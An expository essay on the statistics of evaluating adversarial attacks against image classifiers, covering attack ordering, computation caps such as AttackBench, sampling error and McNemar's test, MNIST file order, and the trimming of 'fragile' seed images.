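If we treat AutoAttack's result as the truth, APGD-CE on 10,000 images would have a typical error of 0.9 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 1.6 points for AutoAttack on 1,000 images. Running the faster attack on more images therefore gives the better estimate. For the network of Zhang and Xu, attacking a few images with all four methods would be more informative than attacking the entire test set with one.

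The single attack also ranks the networks incorrectly. The network of Zhang and Xu appears to be the most robust of the four under APGD-CE but is the least robust under AutoAttack. On all 10,000 test images, another network by Pang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under APGD-CE and zero under AutoAttack.

Evaluators can't know in advance which kind of network they are testing, and this is a strong reason to check the attack before enlarging the sample. Croce and Hein evaluated 49 deterministic models, and for all but one they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

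### Passing only the survivors to the next attack

Because one successful attack per image is enough, an evaluator can start with the attack that needs the least computation and run each later attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. The table applies this method to the network of Mądry and colleagues, which classified 8,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly. The calculation assumes two passes per step for the gradient attacks (FAB may need more) and no early stopping within an attack.

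| Attack | Passes per image | Images left to attack | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 200 | 8,714 | 1.7 million |
| Targeted APGD | 1,800 | 4,475 | 8.1 million |
| Targeted FAB | 1,800 | at most 4,428 | 8.0 million |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | at most 4,428 | 22.1 million |

The total is about 40 million passes, compared with 88 million if all four attacks ran on every image. The reduction is much larger for a network with no defence. If APGD-CE fooled an ordinary network on all of its 9,478 correctly classified images, the evaluation would end after 1.9 million passes. Robust models take more computation to test because more of their images go through the whole sequence of attacks.

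In this case the last two attacks use three-quarters of the computation and fool at most 24 more images, since 4,404 survive all four. Dropping them could still overstate robustness on other networks. On a network by Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack alone reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, while the better of the two APGD attacks left it at 32.34% and FAB fooled none of the correctly classified images. All four together gave 18.50%, lower than any one of them alone, because they succeeded on partly different images.

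Running each later attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to fool does not change the overall reported rate if the attack is untargeted, the perturbation budget is fixed and the model always gives the same answer. If the model uses random numbers, each further attempt is another chance for it to misclassify the image regardless of the attack. The order also changes the success rate of each later attack. Against the network of Mądry and colleagues, targeted APGD fools 49% of the correctly classified seeds when run alone, but only 1.1% to 1.6% of the images it receives when run after APGD-CE, which has already fooled most of the vulnerable ones. Researchers comparing attacks should therefore run each one on all the seeds.

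An evaluator can save more by passing on only a random sample of the survivors. If the first attack succeeds on a share w of the seeds, and the second on a share q of the sampled survivors, the combined success rate is approximately

w + (1 − w)·q

In the earlier example, the evaluator has 10,000 seconds, a weak attack that succeeds on 70% of seeds, and a strong one that succeeds on 80%, including every seed on which the weak attack succeeds. The evaluator runs the weak attack on 5,000 seeds, then runs the strong attack on 50 of the roughly 1,500 on which the weak one failed. The strong attack succeeds on about a third of those 50, so the estimated success rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3, or 80%. The typical error is about two points, half of what it would be if the evaluator spent all the time on the strong attack. However, the 80% is partly extrapolated from those 50 seeds, so it is no longer a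 count of seeds on which an attack actually succeeded.

### Stopping at the first success

An attack can also stop on each image as soon as the model gives a wrong label. This doesn't lower the success rate of an untargeted attack with a fixed budget. It may raise the rate compared with running every step and returning the last image, since a later step can undo an earlier success.

Stopping early does affect other measurements. An attack that looks for the smallest change usually finds a large one first and then reduces it. Suppose the attack first fools the model with a change of size 0.03, and more steps would reduce that to 0.02. If the attack stops at 0.03, the evaluator will record that it failed at a budget of 0.025, although a successful change exists within that budget.

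Images that the model only barely misclassifies are also poor tests of some defences. A defence could easily reject an adversarial image on which the model was unsure, so Xu and colleagues adjusted their attacks to produce wrong labels with high confidence. An attack that stopped at the first wrong label would have made their detector's task easier.

### Tuning on a small sample

Most attacks have settings, such as the loss and the step size, and a strong attack can perform poorly if these are badly chosen. Testing many combinations on the whole test set would take a lot of computation, so evaluators tune the settings on a few images and run the chosen version on more.

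In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) tuned an attack called FMN this way. FMN alternates between taking a gradient step towards a wrong label and adjusting how much the image may change, with the adjustments shrinking as the attack runs. They tried two losses, two optimisers (rules for turning gradients into steps) and four step-size schedules on 100 CIFAR-10 test images and nine defended networks. They then attacked 1,000 other images with the two combinations they selected.

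The choice of loss mattered most. At a budget of 8/255, the average robust accuracy on the tuning images was between 64% and 68% with a loss based on the raw class scores, but between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy. A gap that large is easy to see on 100 images. Chance may explain some of the differences among the better settings, which were at most four points.

Tuning can change the reported rate substantially, in this case by up to 32 points, and usually brings it closer to the truth. The separate test images matter because the winning combination may have scored highest partly by luck. If 16 settings each had a true success rate of 50% and were tested on 100 images with independent results, the best score would be about nine points too high on average. The effect is smaller when all the settings use the same images, but reporting the tuning result would still overstate the attack's success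 rate.

Tuning also takes computation. Testing sixteen combinations on 100 images requires at least 1,600 attacks per network, more than the final test on 1,000 images, and the search also tries several values within each combination. In return, one run of FMN gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas AutoAttack needs a new run for each.

The tuning set probably contained only correctly classified seeds, in which case each robust accuracy reported for it is 100% minus the attack's success rate. Two of the nine networks kept a robust accuracy of 100% under several weak settings, which is possible only if they classified every tuning image correctly. Even a network with a clean accuracy of 95%, which is high for a defended model, would have only about a 0.6% chance of correctly classifying all of 100 random images. If the tuning set did contain only correct seeds, its figures are not directly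 comparable with AutoAttack results for the whole test set.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that builds candidate attacks from existing attacks, losses and ways of simplifying a defended network to make it easier to attack. The program tests the candidates on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. With 64 candidates and 100 images, it would run 6,400 attacks in the first round, at most 3,200 in the second and at most 1,600 in the third, which would leave one candidate. Testing all 64 candidates on 400 images would take 25,600 attacks.

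On a small sample, several candidate attacks may succeed on the same number of images, so the program uses their average loss to break ties. It removes the images on which the winner succeeds before it searches for the next attack in the sequence, and it rejects any candidate that exceeds a per-image time limit.

Yao and colleagues compared their program, which chooses attacks automatically, with AutoAttack's hand-picked combination on 24 defended models. On 10 of them, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. On the other 14, it found about as many and was typically twice as fast. For some defences, AutoAttack therefore gives only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also uses a program to choose the combination of attacks, with the goal of a high success rate in few steps.

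### Capping the number of passes

If two attacks use different amounts of computation, a difference in their success rates may come from the computation rather than the method. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) gave every attack the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, using all 10,000 test images. If every run used the full limit, the evaluation would take about 10 billion passes.

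AttackBench enforces the limit without changing the attacks' code by placing a counter around each model. Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes on an image, the counter returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress. AttackBench keeps the best adversarial image found up to that point, even if the attack would have returned a later, worse one.

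A cap on passes can lower a slow attack's success rate, by an amount that depends on the attack's structure. An attack that looks for the smallest change can spend all 2,000 passes on one search, but an attack with a fixed perturbation budget, such as PGD, has to run at several budgets to find the smallest one that works. Cinà and colleagues allowed ten such runs of about 200 passes, or 100 steps, each. Most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack use 10,000 steps per round by default, so the cap limited their whole search to a small fraction of one round.

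They scored the attacks by a measure they call optimality. For each image they took the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found, and they used these changes to draw the lowest known curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. If ε₀ is the budget at which that curve reaches zero, A* the area under it and A the area under the curve of one attack, then

optimality = (a·ε₀ − A)/(a·ε₀ − A*)

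where a is clean accuracy. With a at 95%, ε₀ at 2.5, A* at 1.0 and A at 1.2, the score is 1.175/1.375, or 85%. An attack scores 100% if it always finds the smallest known change. Images that the model misclassifies from the start count as fooled at a budget of zero.

These are some of the L∞ results on CIFAR-10. The success rate counts changes of any size, so a working attack should reach 100%.

| Attack | Passes per image | Running time | Success rate | Optimality |
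|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 1,213 | 626 seconds | 100% | 97.6% |
| PGD | 1,990 | 282 seconds | 100% | 93.2% |
| FGSM | 60 | 8 seconds | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1,961 | 2,314 seconds | 86.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepFool | 257 | 64 seconds | 98.3% | 46.8% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack took almost 300 times as long as FGSM and scored slightly lower. It ran under the cap, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform with the 400,000 passes its inventors used. PGD made more passes than targeted APGD in less than half the time, so even the number of passes is only a rough guide to running time.

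Cinà and colleagues measured the times on NVIDIA V100 cards, which also date from 2017. Their table doesn't show how many images each time covers, so the times are useful for comparing attacks but not for updating the computing time per image on the GTX 1080.

More computation brought little benefit in some other comparisons too. For L1 changes on ImageNet, APGD scored 98%, while PDPGD scored 97.3% in less than a third of the time. For L1 changes on CIFAR-10, one software library's version of APGD scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original. By default, the library's version started from five random points instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before it could try smaller budgets. Croce and Hein found something similar without a cap on passes. The one published result that AutoAttack did not improve on came from a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. This version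 used about 72,000 passes per image, several times what AutoAttack uses on an image that survives all four of its attacks. It gave a robust accuracy only 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

The amount of computation an attack uses is therefore a poor guide to its strength, and an evaluator may be able to run a stronger attack on more images without using more computation. However, no single attack in AttackBench reached 100% optimality, so combining several good attacks is still safer than using the best one alone.

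On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues saved computation more by running fewer attacks than by using fewer images. They used 5,000 random validation images and four models, but ran only 35 of the 102 implementations, leaving out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. Running all of them would have nearly tripled the work. However, an attack's performance on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to ImageNet. VFGA, a fast L0 attack that stops early, succeeded on 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 images but only 63.6% of the ImageNet images, and an attack that did poorly on CIFAR-10 could conceivably do better on ImageNet.

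They also published a digital fingerprint of each image with the results. Other researchers often use arbitrary subsets that are hard to reconstruct unless someone kept the list. With the fingerprints, a later evaluator can check that a new attack starts from the same images and add it to the ranking without rerunning the other attacks.

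## How far the result depends on which correct images are drawn

Two evaluators who run the same attack on the same model will usually report different success rates if each draws their own correctly classified seeds. With only 100 or 1,000 seeds, the gap can be wide enough to change a conclusion. A short formula gives the likely size of the gap, but only if the evaluators drew their seeds at random rather than taking them from the top of a file or picking them by some rule.

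### The margin of error

For n seeds drawn at random from a large pool, the sampling error of a success rate s is

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

About 95% of random samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The 95% margin of error is therefore 1.96 standard errors.

| Seeds | Margin if s is 50% | Margin if s is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
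| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many seeds. The n in the formula is the number of seeds left after any filter, so the roughly 760 seeds that Prakash and colleagues kept from 1,000 random images give a margin of 3.6 points at 50%, rather than the 3.1 points that 1,000 seeds would give. An evaluator who attacks a whole test set has no sampling error if the question is only about those images. If the test set represents images the model will be given later, a margin of about one point remains even with 10,000 images.

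Yadav and Bottou (2019) use this formula for ordinary error rates in *Cold Case*, a study of the MNIST test set, and point out that it rests on an imperfect approximation. The approximation breaks down when an attack succeeds on every seed, because the formula then gives a margin of zero, even though success on 100 seeds doesn't prove that the attack never fails.

An exact calculation instead finds the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. If the true rate is t, the chance of 100 successes in 100 attempts is t¹⁰⁰. When t is 96.4%, that chance is 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. The basic iterative method fooled MobileNet on all 100 ImageNet seeds that Xu and colleagues used. Even if those seeds had been a random sample, the attack could still fail on about 1,200 of the 34,180 validation images that MobileNet classifies correctly.

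### Two attacks on the same seeds

Suppose one attack succeeds on 92 of 100 seeds and another succeeds on 98 of the same seeds. The exact 95% intervals, roughly 85% to 96% and 93% to 100%, overlap, but that doesn't mean the attacks can't be told apart, because the intervals don't account for the shared seeds. McNemar's test does, by using only the seeds on which one attack succeeds and the other fails. If the attacks were equally good, each of those seeds would be equally likely to favor either one.

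The result depends on whether the second attack's two failures are among the first attack's eight.

| Both attacks fail | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seeds | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 seed | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0 seeds | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven between two equally good attacks. In the top row, it is the chance that six fair coins all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. At the customary threshold of 0.05, the second attack's advantage is significant only in the top row, although the published rates would be 92% and 98% in all three. Readers need the outcome for each seed to run the test, and few papers report it.

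There is an exception when one attack succeeds on every seed, because each failure of the other is then a disagreement. On the 100 ImageNet seeds of Xu and colleagues, the basic iterative method had no failures, FGSM had one and DeepFool had 11. FGSM's one failure is no evidence that it differs from the basic iterative method, while DeepFool's 11 give a p-value of 0.001. When one attack never fails, the other must fail on at least six seeds for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

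*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) illustrates why the overlap matters. A classifier that does better than another on 2% of the images and the same on the rest has a more convincing lead than one that does better on 30% and worse on 28%, though both lead by two percentage points. On 1,000 images, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.000002 in the first case and about 0.4 in the second.

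Keysers used a bootstrap. He drew new test sets from the old one, allowing repeats, and counted how often each classifier did better. A neural network with 42 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images beat a classifier with 56 errors in 96% of these draws, and another with 54 errors in 92%. The same method works for the average size of the change or the average number of queries, where McNemar's test does not apply because the outcomes are not simply success or failure. Like the formula, however, the bootstrap shows no variation if an attack succeeded on every seed, because it then succeeds on every seed in each resample too.

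Testing many pairs of attacks makes it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Twenty attacks form 190 pairs, so the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.00026. If one attack succeeded on every seed, another would then have to fail on at least 13 seeds, instead of six, for the difference to be significant.

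Yadav and Bottou show that pairing can survive a correction of this kind. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and another makes 170, with 40 images that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. The second is still better at the 95% level after 4,545 such comparisons. The margin on the first classifier's own error rate, by contrast, grows to half a percentage point after only 50 experiments, which is too wide to separate 2.0% from 1.7%. (Their approximation is slightly generous with tiny counts. They treat four extra errors and none the other way as enough, but the exact one-sided p-value is 0.06.)

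They also tested this on real data, using their reconstruction of 50,000 MNIST test digits that the dataset's creators had set aside and lost. A small convolutional network misclassified 0.82% of the usual 10,000 test digits but 1.08% of the recovered ones. Other methods also tended to have slightly higher error rates on the recovered digits, but the ranking of classifiers mostly held. If attack researchers keep reusing one list of seeds, their comparisons will likewise probably stay reliable longer than the rates themselves.

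### Why the first 100 images are not a random sample

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues attacked the first 100 that each model classified correctly. Taking images in file order lets anyone reconstruct the list and prevents the evaluator from picking favorable images. But it works like a random draw only if the file is in random order, and the MNIST test file has two distinct halves.

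MNIST contains digits written by two groups, US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. LeCun, Cortes and Burges write in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the web page that distributes the images, that the Census digits are much cleaner and easier to recognise, and that the first 5,000 test images are "cleaner and easier than the last 5,000".

That remark seems to have the two halves reversed. Yadav and Bottou recreated the processing of the original scans closely enough to match each MNIST digit to its source and its writer. They found that high-school students wrote the digits in the first 5,001 test images. The other 4,999 are consecutive scans of digits by 48 Census employees, and these very clean images contribute little to the total test error.

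Both sources agree that the Census digits are easier and differ only on which group comes first. The web page's account of how the test set was built supports Yadav and Bottou. It describes starting with the student digits and then adding Census digits from number 35,000 onwards, which is exactly where the run of consecutive scans that Yadav and Bottou identified begins. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, adds that an early trial of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found the student digits significantly harder. Handwriting may not be the only reason, because the digits were cut out of the two groups' forms by different methods.

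An evaluator who takes the first 100 or 1,000 MNIST images therefore tests only student digits. Digits that are hard to recognise are plausibly also easier to attack, though none of these studies measured this. If they are, the success rate on this sample will be higher than the rate for the whole test set. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of student digits and 50% of Census digits, so that the true rate is 55%. The first 1,000 images would give an estimate of about 60%, with a margin of error of 3 points, which excludes the true rate. Using the first 5,000 images would narrow the margin but leave the estimate near 60%.

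The last 100 images in the file come from one or two people, because each Census employee wrote about 104 of the images in a continuous block. If one person's digits tend to be similarly easy or hard to attack, these 100 images carry much less information than 100 independent draws, and the formula understates the error.

Shuffling the file once and publishing the order would keep the advantages of a fixed list and remove both problems.

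### Fragile images

Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether correctly classified images are interchangeable, as researchers assume when they draw seed images at random. They found very large differences among the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their models classified correctly.

They attacked every image with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and MI-FGSM, an iterative gradient attack that carries momentum from one step to the next. PGD and MI-FGSM ran for 50 steps, and no pixel value could change by more than 38 levels out of 255. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class and could switch to another if it failed, for up to five attempts. After every step, they checked whether the labels from the other six models had changed, and they kept the smallest perturbation that fooled each model. Any wrong label from one of these models counted as a transfer.

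Across the 42 pairs of source and target, each attack had 799,050 chances to transfer. PGD transferred 173,542 times (22%), the Carlini-Wagner attack 115,688 times (14%) and MI-FGSM 535,775 times (67%). Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred in fewer than five of the 42 pairs and 1,743 in more than 25.

Ozbulak and colleagues then replaced the attacks with two kinds of random noise and a uniform shift in brightness, all limited to the same maximum size as the attacks. At least one of these disturbances changed at least one model's label on 9,615 of the 19,025 images. They call these images fragile. Attacks starting from fragile images transferred far more often than those starting from the other 9,410.

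The test that labeled half of the images fragile was easy to fail. An image counted as fragile if at least one of seven models, including AlexNet from 2012, changed its label, and the brightness test alone tried 77 settings. If each model changed its label on 10% of the images, independently of the others, 52% of the images would count as fragile. The maximum change was almost five times the 8/255 that RobustBench allows on CIFAR-10. The figure does not mean that noise would fool any one model on half of its correct images.

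### Predicting which images are fragile

Finding fragile images by attacking all of them would defeat the purpose of using a small sample. Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the confidence scores for the unaltered image, and settled on the ratio

Q = second-highest class probability / highest class probability

An image whose top two scores are 60% and 30% has a Q of 0.5, and one with 90% and 3% has a Q of 0.03. A high Q means that the second-highest score is close to the highest.

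For PGD, Q had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of transfers and −0.64 with the L2 change needed. The correlations were about as strong for the Carlini-Wagner attack and weaker for MI-FGSM. One minus the highest probability did about as well as Q, with a correlation of 0.61 with PGD transfers. Correlations of this size account for only about a third of the variation between individual images, but Q still separates groups of images sharply. The table gives the average transfer success when the seeds come only from one end of the ranking by Q.

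| Attack, source and target | Lowest tenth | Lowest quarter | All seeds | Highest quarter | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ViT-B to ViT-L | 27.5% | 32.2% | 44.7% | 63.0% | 72.8% |
| PGD, ViT-L to AlexNet | 1.7% | 4.7% | 34.2% | 75.1% | 88.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ViT-L to AlexNet | 0.0% | 0.2% | 12.5% | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| MI-FGSM, ViT-L to AlexNet | 80.6% | 83.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 98.9% |

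PGD images made on ViT-L hardly ever fool AlexNet when the seeds are the most confidently classified tenth, but nearly always do when the seeds are the least confidently classified tenth. The choice of seeds matters much less for MI-FGSM, which succeeds on most images in either group.

### Ten thousand random samples

A random sample should contain easy and hard images in about the right proportions, so none of this shows that one would mislead anyone. To test that, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of the 19,025 seeds at random, recorded the transfer success for each pair of models, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. They chose 1,000 because it seemed to be the most common number in earlier ImageNet studies. They reported that the lowest and highest results differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, and concluded that random sampling can produce conflicting results. That figure matches PGD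 attacks transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, whose success ranged from 38.7% to 51.2% across the draws. Their supplement contains slightly wider gaps, such as 13.6 points for PGD from AlexNet to SqueezeNet.

They did not compare this gap with ordinary sampling error, so the calculation here is new. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error for 1,000 seeds is 1.58 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve are on average 7.7 standard errors apart, or 12.2 points. The pair with the 12.5-point gap had an average success rate of 44.7%, and its seeds came from a finite pool. Adjusting for both lowers the expected gap to 11.8 points, so sampling error alone explains nearly all of the observed gap.

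The gap is also between the highest and lowest results from 10,000 draws, far more than any evaluator makes. Two independent samples of 1,000 seeds would differ by less than about 4.2 points 95% of the time, and the chance of a difference of 12.5 points or more is roughly one in 100 million. Two samples of 100, however, can easily differ by 10 points.

Fragile images do not widen this spread. For a given attack and pair of models, the attack either succeeds or fails on each seed, and the standard error depends only on the share of successes. A pool with some very easy and some very hard images therefore has the same sampling error as a pool of moderately difficult images with the same average success rate.

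### Does trimming make the results more stable?

Ozbulak and colleagues propose removing the images with the highest and lowest Q before sampling. They report that removing a quarter of the images from each end, which left 9,511, cut the largest gap from 12.5 points to 7.6. Both figures are for the same pair of vision transformers.

By the argument above, trimming can reduce the spread of a success rate only by moving the average further from 50% or by shrinking the pool so much that different samples share more of their images. The table compares the published gaps for PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L with the gaps that random sampling should produce when both effects are included.

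| Seeds in the pool | Number | Average success | Published gap | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19,025 | 44.7% | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Lowest tenth by Q | 1,904 | 27.5% | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Lowest quarter | 4,758 | 32.2% | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Highest quarter | 4,758 | 63.0% | 11.8 | 10.4 |
| Highest tenth | 1,904 | 72.8% | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| All but the two extreme tenths | 15,219 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 11.7 |
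| All but the two extreme quarters | 9,511 | 42.0% | 7.6 | 11.4 |

The first five rows fit reasonably well, given that the gap would vary by about half a point from one set of 10,000 draws to the next. The small gaps for the two extreme tenths make sense because a sample of 1,000 is more than half of a pool of 1,904. The last two rows do not fit. The gap should hardly shrink with a pool of 9,511, so the smaller pool does not explain the gap of 7.6. Using about 100 draws instead of 10,000, or samples of about 2,000 seeds, would explain it, but the paper describes neither.

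Other results in the supplement also differ from what random draws should produce. With the same trimming, the gaps for PGD on the other six pairs range from 7.5 to 10.8 points, so the vision transformers show one of the larger improvements. For MI-FGSM from ViT-L to AlexNet, the untrimmed gap is 8.9 points, although sampling error should produce a gap of about 5.5. Until someone repeats the draws, the drop from 12.5 to 7.6 is weak evidence that trimming stabilises success rates.

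The case for removing extreme images is stronger when measuring the average size of the change. This average depends on how much the images differ, so removing extreme ones can make it more stable. Ozbulak and colleagues report that the largest gap in average L2 change fell from 1.01 to 0.71 with those images removed.

### What trimming removes

Even if trimming made the success rate more stable, the rate would apply to a different set of images. In the supplement, the Carlini-Wagner attack from ViT-L to AlexNet succeeds on 12.5% of all seeds but only 4.0% of those left after a quarter are removed from each end. A random sample of 1,000 seeds would estimate the 12.5% with a margin of error of about 2 points. Trimming lowers the rate by 8.5 points, about four times that margin, and drawing more seeds from the trimmed pool would not correct the difference.

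Most of the missing successes came from the high-Q images, which are the ones an attacker would want. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that fragile images could easily be used to get around defences. An evaluator who removes fragile images to get a more typical result also removes the part of the pool where the model is weakest.

The worry behind the proposal is reasonable, since a successful attack on a fragile image may owe little to the attacker's skill. But a control with random noise addresses this without dropping any seeds, and reporting the success rate separately for fragile and other images would give still more information. Trimming by each model's own confidence scores also gives different models different seeds, which the common correct set was meant to prevent.

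Q is better used for stratified sampling. An evaluator can divide the pool into groups by Q and draw from each group in proportion to its size. This keeps any sample from having too many easy images by chance, and it leaves the population unchanged. For PGD from ViT-L to AlexNet, splitting the pool into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter would cut the standard error by about 15%, as much as using almost 40% more seeds would. Between the two vision transformers, where Q predicts success less well, the reduction would be only about 3%.

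For most evaluations, it is enough to draw a random sample, publish the list of images and report an interval. The result is then an estimate for all correctly classified images, and readers can judge its uncertainty. Trimming makes sense only if the evaluator wants to know about typical images and says so.

### Errors that land on a neighbouring label

A high Q often means that ImageNet has another class that looks much the same. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) looked at which wrong labels the transferred images received, reusing about 289,000 PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples from the study of source images.

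In 71% of the cases, the wrong label was among the five most likely labels for the unaltered seed. (The count printed beside that figure would make it nearly 75%.) Every seed was classified correctly, so these errors all fell on the labels ranked second to fifth, out of 999 possible wrong labels. Almost 60% fell on the labels ranked second or third.

Many of the errors were confusions between similar animals. ImageNet has 130 classes of dogs and their relatives, and when an attack started from an image in one of these classes, the wrong label was another class in the group 85% of the time. A wrong label picked at random would be in the group 13% of the time. For images from the 59 bird classes, the wrong label was another bird 71% of the time.

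Pictures of dogs were also easier to attack. Across both attacks and all 42 pairs of models, 25% of the attempts that started from a dog picture transferred, compared with 17% of the rest. The mix of classes in a random sample makes little difference, because a sample with 200 dogs per 1,000 instead of the usual 130 or so would raise the overall rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. A test set of mostly animals could raise it more.

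Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count the same as a self-driving car misreading a road sign. If only labels outside the seed's top five counted as successes, the average transfer rate for the two attacks would fall from 18% to about 5%. That stricter rule would suit an evaluator worried about serious mistakes, but it would be wrong for testing a system meant to tell breeds apart.

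The attacks probably made near misses more common by keeping the smallest change that altered the target's label. Such a change usually pushes an image just over the boundary to its closest rival label. An attack that used its whole budget might have pushed more of the images to unrelated labels, so the 71% may not hold for such attacks.
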